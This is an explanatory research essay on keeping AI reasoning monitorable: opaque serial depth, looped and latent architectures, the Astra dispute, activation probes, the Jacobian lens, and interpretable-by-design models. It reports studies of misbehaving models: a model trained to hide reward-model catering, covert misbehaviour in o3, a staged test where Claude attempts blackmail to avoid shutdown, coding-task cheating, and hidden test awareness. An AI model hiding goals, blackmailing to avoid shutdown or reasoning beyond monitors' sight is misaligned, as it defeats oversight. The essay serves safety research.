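The cost of readable reasoning depends on what a developer holds fixed. If a smaller model with more readable reasoning has to match a larger model's performance, the developer needs more computing power. Suppose the larger model costs $1 per answer, and the smaller one costs a quarter as much per token but writes eight times as many tokens. The smaller model's answer then costs $2.

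If the developer has already decided to spend the extra money, it could use it to make the larger model reason for longer or to switch to the smaller model. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that switching to the smaller model gave much better monitorability with "only a small capability hit".

That finding may not apply widely. OpenAI measured capability on science questions, competition mathematics and programming problems, which are close to the subjects it had trained the models on, so a smaller model might lose more on unfamiliar work. The comparison also leaves out waiting time, which could matter to a programmer whose agent writes eight times as much. Above all, the smaller model replaces a large model running at low effort, so a company that needs its best model at full effort has no smaller model to switch to.

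OpenAI's method of asking a model follow-up questions works after the answer is finished, so a developer can reserve the extra computation for suspicious cases. Repeating the question and giving the monitor all the new reasoning improved monitoring further, although OpenAI tried only a few kinds of question and calls the results preliminary. Readable text also keeps down the cost of monitoring, because a weaker model can do it. Baker and colleagues found that GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, by reading its reasoning.

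### Loops and latent reasoning

Changing a model's architecture can remove its need to write out its reasoning. In a recurrent-depth model, the first layers turn the input into activations, and a block of middle layers processes them. The model feeds the block's output back into the same block one or more times before the final layers produce a token. Because each loop uses the same weights, the model gains depth without storing more layers. Some designs can also use more loops for harder tokens.

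Normally, a model finishes each pass by choosing one token and feeding it back in. In a latent reasoning design such as Meta's COCONUT, the model instead feeds back its final activations, a long list of numbers, and can do so many times before returning to text. This list can carry far more information than one token, which is part of the appeal, but nobody can read it directly.

The simplified count below illustrates how much the two designs differ. The figures assume a 60-layer model and, for the looped version, that the whole stack repeats. They are not measurements of any real model.

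| Design | Calculation between readable points | Layers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | One pass per written token | 60 |
| Looped transformer | Four passes per written token | 240 |
| Latent reasoning | 1,000 passes before any text | 60,000 |

A looped model with 240 layers of hidden calculation still has to write text during a long problem, though less often, whereas a model that can take 1,000 latent steps may not have to write anything until it gives its answer.

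### Measuring how much a model can do unseen

Counting layers is a rough method, because engineers don't agree on what counts as a layer and some layers do more than others. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use a measure from the theory of computation. They break a model's calculation into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and connect each operation to the ones that use its result. The depth is the length of the longest path through this network, so operations that can happen at the same time don't add to it. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because four of the additions can happen at once, then two, then one.

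Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through a point people can read. The formal definition takes the smallest such length among all networks of reasonable size that compute the same function, so that inefficient programming doesn't make a model look deeper than it is. Nobody can practically find that minimum for a large model, so the researchers calculate the depth of one network that computes the function, which gives an upper bound.

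For Google's Gemma 3 models, with written tokens as the readable points, the bounds run from 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. The largest model therefore has 27 times as many parameters but only about 2.6 times the depth. Longer text adds very little. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the bound is

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds just 20 operations. Making ordinary transformers bigger increases what they can do unseen, but slowly.

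In a latent design, depth grows in proportion to the number of latent steps. If the model also stores its memories as activations that it can read, process and rewrite across sessions, text length and the number of layers no longer limit that depth.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also built a calculator that takes seconds where a person needs hours, though its bounds are about 28% higher. It gave a bound on depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which saves computing power by sending each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. If mixture-of-experts models generally had lower depth, a popular way of saving money would also help oversight. Later figures for Gemma 4 make this doubtful, since the mixture-of-experts version has a bound of 21,235 and a larger conventional version has a bound of only 13,750.

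Someone still has to decide what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text, or considering what training optimised the text for. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues wanted a rule that a company could apply before training, so in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) they count a point in the model's computation as readable if the model first learned to produce human-style material there, can output only tokens from that vocabulary, and hasn't been altered to treat those tokens as a code for something else.

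For a standard transformer, they estimate depth as

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the width of the activations and S the length of the text, with each logarithm rounded up. Take the 60-layer model in the table and give it a width of 8,192 and a text length of 131,072 tokens. Its depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Looping the whole stack four times would raise that to 20,640. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, so four loops would take a mid-sized model past all of them. (The Gemma 4 bound above comes from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' calculator, which counts operations differently, so the two scales don't match.)

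This rule is convenient, but it depends on how the text began, so a model whose reasoning turned to gibberish during reinforcement learning would keep the same depth. Sheffield and colleagues intend the number to accompany direct tests of monitorability, not to replace them. They also acknowledge that their definition overstates the depth of one open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because it counts long chains of trivial operations. But the measure would give outside evaluators a definite number to confirm under Redwood's proposal for tracking architecture.

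### A new design that stayed mostly readable

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma shows why a new architecture shouldn't be assumed unreadable until someone has checked. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly until the text settles, rather than writing from left to right. Between revisions it passes along the current tokens and lists of numbers that summarise its guesses for each position. A later word can influence an earlier one, and the model can weigh several candidates for the same position without this showing in the final text.

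In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated two bounds on DiffusionGemma's depth. The bound is 608,016 if nobody can read what passes between revisions, which is 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model, and 23,571, or 1.1 times, if people can. The higher figure assumes 48 revisions, but the model normally stops after 12 to 16.

The researchers tested which figure was fairer by limiting what the number lists could carry. At each position, they kept information about only the eight most likely tokens, or only tokens with a probability above 3%. Performance on coding, mathematics and science tests stayed the same. The information the model needed could therefore pass through a small set of words, which were often guesses at nearby parts of the final text. Monitors did about as well on DiffusionGemma as on Gemma 4.

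Keeping the reasoning readable barely reduced performance, at least on those tests, but this result depends on details of the design. DiffusionGemma builds its lists of numbers from its word predictions, which keeps them close to language, and the researchers warn that a different design or much more reinforcement learning could make them opaque. Reading each intermediate state also doesn't fully explain how the model got from one to the next. Engels and colleagues found signs that the model reasons out of order, which is harder to follow than a conventional chain of thought.

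### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

At the start of September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, says the method applies to part of the model and can reduce the computing power each prompt needs, but gives no figure for the saving. Recurrent depth by itself adds computation, because the same layers run more than once for each token, so the saving must come from somewhere else. The model might need fewer stored weights to reach the same quality, or it might write fewer tokens, in which case the saving would come from reducing the text that monitors can read.

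Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, which dates from 2023. He said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He also said monitoring was becoming harder, but for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture. He promised more detail about Astra's design later. His essay of 6 September discusses monitoring at length but doesn't describe the architecture, and OpenAI did not say in its public replies how many loops Astra uses or how much they save.

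The factor of two rules out the most alarming possibility, a model that reasons in latent form for thousands of steps. It is less informative about how much depth increased from one model to the next. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. They estimate that even a doubling equals years of ordinary growth in depth. Their claim that Astra uses loops at all relies on press reports.

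Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs Guidelight AI Standards, wrote before Pachocki's reply that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the step "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had needed the agents' chains of thought to work out what happened in the attack on Hugging Face. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research was concerned that, having built the loop, OpenAI could run it many more times and destroy the value of monitoring.

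Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low. He worried that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and he asked Pachocki to help establish an industry standard with precise technical terms. Several of the experts in Kahn's article shared this concern, and were less troubled by Astra itself than by the possibility that rivals might copy and extend the method.

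Adler's charge goes further than the published norms. The position paper, which Pachocki, Shlegeris and Kokotajlo co-wrote, recommends that developers weigh such a change and document it. The Frontier Model Forum's norm is a preference, all else equal, and a company that gains efficiency can argue that all else was not equal. The concern about precedent is harder to dismiss, because it applies even if Astra is readable. If two loops are acceptable, there is no obvious reason to stop at three, and neither the norms nor OpenAI's promise about monitorability sets a limit on the number of loops.

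It is also unclear whether the loop contributed to Astra's lower monitorability scores. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that Korbak, who has since joined OpenAI, attributes the drop to greater intelligence rather than architecture. Sheffield and colleagues say that public evidence is consistent with added depth being a significant contributor. Under either explanation, Astra would solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning, so that result doesn't favor one over the other. Astra's control over its own reasoning rose during reinforcement learning, which fits a cause in training somewhat better, since the number of layers doesn't normally change during training. A convincing answer would require comparing otherwise similar models with and without the loop, which OpenAI is in the best position to do.

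### How large the tax is

The best available evidence is OpenAI's experiment with smaller models, which suggests that keeping reasoning readable means accepting either slightly less capability or noticeably more computing. The result applies to one family of models and to work that a smaller model can do. With its most capable model, a company gives up whatever it could have gained from the methods it turned down, and outsiders rarely learn about those methods.

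It is uncertain whether training rules make models more or less safe overall. According to the position paper, it is plausible, though far from clear, that some process supervision would substantially improve how models behave. If so, developers who refuse to use it would lose some safety as well as some performance. For architecture, the published depth figures show how much reasoning a design could do unseen, but not how much better its answers would be, so doubling a model's depth could improve them a great deal or hardly at all.

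The tax can also change while the readable model stays the same. If latent reasoning remains hard to train or offers only slight gains, developers will give up little by keeping to text. If a rival makes it work well, keeping to text could mean a slower or weaker product, and agreements to share that burden would matter much more. Pachocki expects progress in AI to be increasingly limited by how much confidence developers have in their monitoring, which would push them back toward readable text. A company that took this seriously would have to weigh the computing power an unreadable model saved against the delay from checking it.

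## What can research into a model's internal workings show, and does it merit more investment?

Even when a model solves a problem without writing down any steps, whoever runs it can record every number in its calculation. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from those numbers. Researchers hope it can help with oversight by revealing what the model's text leaves out.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to believe that reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, have odd biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained it to cater to these biases and not to reveal that it does so. When someone asks this model for a banana bread recipe, it tends to add chocolate. The user sees a slightly unusual recipe, and an auditor would want to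 know why the chocolate is there.

### Activation probes

Probes are the most mature method. To build one for the chocolate model, researchers would collect some prompts on which it caters to a bias and others on which it doesn't. They would run them all and save the activations from a middle layer. A training program then finds a set of weights that gives high scores to the first group and low scores to the second. In the simplest version, the score for a new prompt is

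score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

where n is the number of tokens, x₁ to xₙ are the activations at each token, and w is the set of learned weights. The probe raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. It costs very little to run, because the model has already computed the activations.

Researchers have to know what to look for before they can build a probe. For example, they wouldn't build one for catering to reward models unless they already suspected that behavior. A high probe score also shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model may not be using it.

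*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of probes for use in a product. The aim was to detect users asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, and the findings shaped the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on live traffic.

Long prompts were the main difficulty. Suppose ten consecutive suspicious tokens score 1 and all others score 0. The average score is 0.01 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but 0.00001 in a prompt of a million, which is too low to reveal the attack. The researchers' preferred probe instead takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and reports the highest one, which would be 1 in both cases. Using long prompts to train an older design also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

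The table compares two probes with two language models that read the same prompts and judged them directly.

| Classifier | Long-prompt attacks missed | Attacks spread over several turns missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Preferred probe | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
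| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 20.9% | 33.9% | 2.21% |

The preferred probe has a weighted error close to that of the language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the probe for the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the doubtful 8% or so gives a lower error than using either alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. However, the margins of error are wide, and many overlap.

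The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a probe can score 2.64% and still miss more than 40% of disguised attacks. That weighting makes sense for a product whose users are mostly honest, but it also means these probes would not stop a determined attacker, as Kramár and colleagues acknowledge. Because the probes are designed to detect malicious requests from people, their success is little evidence that a probe could catch a model hiding its own aims.

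### Feature dictionaries and circuit tracing

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers don't have to choose a concept in advance. A single number in a model's activations rarely represents a single idea, because the model stores ideas as patterns across many numbers. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of these patterns, called features, and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few active features. On the banana bread prompt, an auditor might notice a feature that is otherwise active on text about reward models, without having thought to look for it.

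Features have no labels, so a person or another model has to read the passages that activate each one most strongly and guess what they have in common. Training the dictionary is also expensive, and the few features it picks out never reproduce the activations exactly, so some of what the model is doing remains hidden.

Circuit tracing takes a dictionary, one prompt and one output, and estimates how much each feature contributed to later features and to the words the model wrote. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph. For the banana bread, it might show a path from "recipe" through "reward models like chocolate" to the word "chocolate", which is the kind of answer the auditor wants. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face site, notes that Anthropic used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku to trace hidden multi-step reasoning, the planning of a poem and circuits for handling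 several languages.

However, each graph explains only one output. Another recipe would need a new graph, and even a thousand graphs would not prove that the model caters to its graders only when it writes recipes. Reading the graphs also takes training. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the outputs of both methods as complex objects that need interpretation.

### Turning activations into words

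Anthropic published two ways around this problem in 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a system trained to describe a set of activations in ordinary text and then rebuild the activations from that text alone. A good reconstruction suggests that the description captured much of the information in the activations. The description can use whole sentences, which can express relations between ideas that a list of features can't. But the method is costly, and the description can include things that were never in the activations.

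The cheaper method is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced in July. It works out which words a given set of activations would make the model more likely to say, now or later. The researchers measure how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would change the activations at the final layer, for the current token and all later ones. They average the result over 1,000 varied prompts, which leaves a single table of numbers, J, for each layer. To read a set of activations h, they calculate

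word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here W is the table the model uses at its last step to turn activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into proportions that add up to one. The output is a ranked list of words.

Averaging over many prompts makes the list informative. A pattern might lead to a word by accident in any one context, but if it pushes towards the same word across many contexts, it is more likely to stand for the idea behind that word.

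The researchers then tested whether the model uses these patterns. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and the lens showed "soccer" just before the model answered. When they replaced the soccer pattern with the one for rugby, the model said it had thought of rugby. In a stricter version, they split the model's representation of each idea into the part the lens can read and the rest. Although the readable part was only 6–7% of the whole, swapping it put the new idea among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

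Completely removing the readable patterns left the model able to write fluently and classify text, but badly damaged its ability to reason through several steps without writing them down. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. This fits the argument that written reasoning serves as working memory, and suggests the lens will be most useful when a model writes out the least reasoning.

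On the chocolate model, the lens listed "reward" or "bias" among its top 25 words at the start of answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a similar model without the hidden aim. But the researchers already knew which words to count. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat", so an auditor who suspected nothing might have missed them.

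The most disputed result comes from a staged test in which Sonnet 4.5 reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. The lens showed "leverage" and part of "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the patterns for words like "fake", the model wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

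Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, is wary of this result. He reviewed the paper at Anthropic's invitation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). His concern is that a model that can't easily write "fake" will write less often about being in a test, whether or not it has recognised one, and what it writes affects what it does next. He still expects some real effect, since the model had not attempted blackmail even in the unaltered runs where it never mentioned a test.

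Nanda accepts the central finding, and his team reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He expects the lens to be good at suggesting explanations but much weaker at confirming them, with many false positives. Gurnee and colleagues are also cautious. The lens can name only ideas that fit in a single token, and some of its lists make no sense to anyone. It may also never show a habit that training has made automatic, such as adding chocolate without silent deliberation.

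### Audits of models with planted flaws

Researchers can plant a flaw in a model to test whether their tools can detect it. Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate the chocolate model without telling them what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden aim, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. Searching the training data was one of the ways the successful teams found the aim, so this contest among four teams can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data.

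A fairer comparison keeps the investigator the same and changes the tools. *AuditBench* (2026) sets an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for hidden behaviours in a model and gives it one extra tool at a time. Some tools read or alter the model's activations, while others need no internal access and vary how the agent questions the model, for example by writing the opening words of the model's reply. This tests internal tools against skilled questioning, which is harder to beat than a single direct question.

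Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, in an automated test of this general kind, agents equipped with natural language autoencoders beat the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. This partly answers the doubt about the four teams. In Nanda's reading of Anthropic's trials with an auditing agent, the Jacobian lens was moderately better than feature dictionaries and matched the autoencoders in some settings. It was much worse at detecting reward hacking, perhaps because no single token expresses the idea.

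A planted flaw may also be easier to find than a natural one. Nanda points out that training a model on a narrow topic can keep that topic active in the model all the time. In another Anthropic experiment, Gurnee and colleagues tracked words such as "fake" and "secretly" in a model that was first trained on documents about cheating on coding tasks and then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. The words were already prominent after the training on documents, so they may partly reflect the content of those documents. A bad habit that a model picked up by accident might leave a fainter trace.

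### Letting outsiders look inside

Most of these methods need access to a model's weights or activations, which companies rarely share for their best models. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, argues for wider access. Its main argument concerns models that recognise when they are being tested. In one experiment with OpenAI's o3, removing the passages in which the model reasoned about being tested raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. An outside evaluator can't run that experiment without permission to edit the model's reasoning.

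Reading the text isn't enough either, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found signs of unspoken test awareness in 6.5% of cases with Claude Mythos Preview, which mentioned being tested in only 0.8%. Internal readings could therefore help researchers interpret a drop in how often a model writes that it suspects a test. But the 6.5% figure depends on the accuracy of tools that nobody can fully check.

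Apollo Research wants evaluators to have the raw chain of thought, activations, permission to fine-tune, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It proposes that outside testers get access equivalent to what the developer's own staff used in their tests, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from this rule, but that doesn't weaken the argument for equal access. Developers have real secrets to protect, and the proposed solution is to test in a sealed environment, which someone still has to design and pay for.

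Open-weight models partly solve this problem. Nanda's team needed only an advance draft of the paper and the weights of the Qwen model. Researchers can use such models to test whether a method works, but not to find out what a company's unreleased model is doing.

### The case for spending more

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a race between understanding models and making them more capable. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, but feared that very powerful systems might arrive around the same time or earlier. The United States government's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness under the defence research agency DARPA, but did not specify its funding. The plan cited poor understanding of how models work as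 an obstacle to using them where lives are at stake.

Public and charitable funding for interpretability is modest. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. AISI opened its Alignment Project in July with £15 million. Interpretability is only part of what each fund covers. Private investors have put in more. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, raised $50 million in April 2025 and $150 million in February 2026.

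Spending on capability is far greater. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years through a project called Stargate. Spread evenly, that is $125 billion a year, or about 3,000 times the Open Philanthropy fund. The comparison is rough, since data centres also serve customers and companies don't always carry out such plans, but no reasonable correction would close the gap.

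Developers seldom publish how many people they assign to this work. Anthropic's paper on natural language autoencoders has 20 authors and Google DeepMind's paper on probes has seven, but author counts indicate only the size of a project, not of the department.

Some of this research needs little computing power. Nanda found that a usable Jacobian lens needs only about ten short prompts, which makes it practical even for the largest models. For methods like this, skilled people and access to models are probably scarcer than hardware, so grants for researchers may achieve more than the same money spent on computing. Feature dictionaries take much more computing power, because a new one must be trained for each new model.

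Timing is a better argument for more investment than how little is spent now, since a small budget doesn't show that more money would be well spent. Taylor and colleagues regard internal methods as a promising backup that can't yet make up for losses elsewhere, and AISI's later tests suggest that those losses have begun. If chains of thought become much less informative in two years, research that starts then will be too late to replace them.

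### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that more funding would achieve much. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that years of effort to reverse-engineer models had produced little of practical use. They also suspect that systems this complex have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They want researchers to start with how a model as a whole represents ideas, then work down to its parts.

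In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers built on dictionary features did worse than plain linear probes at spotting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and it made basic work on dictionaries a lower priority. In December the team announced that it would take a more pragmatic approach, starting from a concrete problem, trying simple methods first and measuring progress on tasks with checkable results.

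The dispute is narrower than the title of Hendrycks and Hiscott's article implies. Probes and the Jacobian lens both read a model's representations without reconstructing its mechanism, which is close to what the two critics recommend. Nanda similarly notes that the lens shows which variables a model is holding but not how the model computes them. The July paper is therefore good evidence that reading representations works, but little evidence that anyone will soon explain a large model from the bottom up.

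*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) concedes that the field has had too little practical effect and blames the way it judges success. Researchers can publish a new method without showing that it has a practical use. At a 2025 workshop devoted to practical interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were marked as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. When other researchers compared ways of steering a model's behaviour, prompting and fine-tuning often beat the interpretability methods.

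Orgad and colleagues propose judging a finding by whether it leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and whether anyone has tested that the decision helps. Google DeepMind's probes easily meet both conditions. Finding "reward" and "bias" in the chocolate model would meet the first if it led an auditor to search the training data. This is a sensible standard for funders, although adopting it doesn't guarantee that more of the research will meet it. They also want to keep some exploratory work, and the Jacobian lens is a good reason to do so, because this practical tool came from a scientific question about how models hold ideas.

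Nanda has raised a different objection, that interpretability can't give high assurance by itself. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argued that current methods miss things and that researchers have no complete account of a model to check them against, so finding no sign of deception doesn't show that there is none. He thinks other methods share this weakness and recommends interpretability as one of several layers of defence. In his 2026 review, he still knew of essentially no interpretability technique that reliably flags everything important.

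A model might also use concepts that people don't have. The Jacobian lens would work poorly on these because it can only output words from the model's vocabulary. Nanda warns that extensive training in latent reasoning could make this worse by moving a model's internal patterns away from human language. People can sometimes learn unfamiliar concepts, however. Orgad and colleagues cite work that extracted new chess concepts from a model's internals and taught them to human players. Probes can also detect a concept that has no name, given examples of it. But the chess researchers could check whether the players improved, while an auditor who finds a strange concept in a general-purpose model may have no such test.

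The evidence supports spending more on interpretability tools, provided they have to beat cheap alternatives at a stated task, and on giving outsiders the access they need to test them. On the same evidence, finding no problems in a scan of a model's internal workings is not enough reason to release it.

### Returns beyond safety

Some of this spending pays for itself. Orgad and colleagues describe a robotics project that identified harmful training demonstrations and achieved leading results with a third of the original data. They also expect interpretability to reduce the trial and error in designing new architectures. Research on models built to be readable from the start is separate but could draw on the same findings.

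Gurnee and colleagues used their results to design a new training method. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on well-reasoned reflections. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. On a test of whether it would admit that a software bug was invented, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the ethics-related patterns that the training had added raised the score to 0.22, so most of the improvement depended on those patterns.

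Both kinds of return could weaken oversight. A developer that learns to build stronger models more cheaply has less time to understand each one. Once training has filled a model's activations with words such as "honest", finding those words there is weaker evidence that the model is honest. OpenAI kept its graders away from the chain of thought for the same reason.

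## Can models be built to be understandable from the start?

Researchers use probes, feature dictionaries and lenses to explain models that weren't trained to be understandable. Another approach is to restrict a model's design or training so that people can follow how it reaches its outputs. The best-known argument for this approach is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which is about software used in criminal justice and healthcare.

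She objects to explaining a black box (a model too complicated or secret for people to follow) with a second model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and it may reach the same outputs in a different way. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that used race to imitate COMPAS, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS may have used only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

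Rudin also argues that a model can be understandable without being less accurate. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Longer forms also leave more room for error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team much more, because it exposed errors in the data.

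This claim is about structured data, such as a table whose columns already mean something. A language model receives tokens whose meaning depends on the words around them, so the model has to learn useful features during training. Its output is also open-ended text, and nobody knows a short list of rules that can write working software. Rudin's examples therefore can't show whether an understandable language model would be weaker.

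### Removing most of the connections

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron (a small unit of calculation within a layer) has many connections and takes part in many unrelated tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models in which most weights are zero. Setting a weight to zero effectively removes a connection. After each training step, the program keeps only the largest weights in each table and sets the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training proceeds. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 survives. With so few connections, a model is less able to spread one idea across many neurons.

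The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. To find the circuit for each task, they looked for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86% (e^−0.15). They then counted the connections in each circuit and took the geometric mean across the tasks.

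The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers its type, and a later layer copies the type to the end of the text. On average, circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict mistakes. One model calculated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text, so they expected a very long list to dilute the average and cause an error. It did, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

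The trade-off is easiest to see on a graph with prediction error along the bottom and circuit size up the side, where the best models sit at the lower left. Suppose a model has 100 million weights, of which 10 million are not zero. Cutting the nonzero weights to 1 million makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse, so the model moves down and to the right. Raising the total to 1 billion while keeping 1 million nonzero weights gives training more places to put them, which improves both measures. A designer could then allow more nonzero weights until the larger model predicted as well as the original, and its circuits would still be smaller.

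Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable capability, both in training and in use. At that rate, matching a dense model that cost $1 million to train would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. Better software could close part of this gap, but chips run dense models more efficiently. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on dense blocks of numbers and only about 60 trillion on other work. The researchers also struggled to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

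The researchers see more promise in using sparse models to study dense ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. Changing the sparse model's record of the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to write the other type. A second experiment had a weaker effect. A developer could save computing power by building a bridged sparse model only for a narrow subject, such as deception.

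A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of whole circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike in the dense models. This strengthens the evidence that sparsity makes models easier to understand, but the experiments used small models and don't address the cost of sparsity.

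### Routing predictions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck makes a model score a list of named concepts and then base its prediction on those scores. The strict version often loses accuracy because it discards anything the list leaves out, according to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026). On the fairly easy task of sorting text into categories, the classifiers in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) performed about as well as ordinary ones and sometimes better.

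Writing text requires far more concepts. In August 2026 the company Guide Labs presented Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to use named concepts from the start of its training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the model scores each possible next word:

word score = sum of the concepts' contributions + remainder

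Suppose "insulin" scores 6, with 3.5 from a concept for diabetes treatment, 1.5 from other concepts and 1 from the remainder. An auditor who removes the diabetes concept at this point knows the score will fall to exactly 2.5. But a large remainder would leave much of the score unexplained, so the training penalises it.

No suitable list of concepts existed, so the company had a language model tag 44 million passages, then grouped the tags and had a language model name the groups. The final list has 33,732 labels, which a smaller model applied to the training text.

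Nine annotators then checked a sample of 100 concepts, seeing the most characteristic words of each but not its name. They judged the words to share a recognisable idea in 55% of responses, to be borderline in 27% and to be incoherent in 17%. In a second round, eight annotators rated possible names for 34 concepts. The machine-written names did at least about as well as human-written ones, and far better than decoys.

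This study tested only a small part of the dictionary, not the trained model, so it can't show that the matching variable in the model carries only the idea on its label. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also carries information about gender. An auditor could calculate the variable's effect correctly and still misunderstand what it represents.

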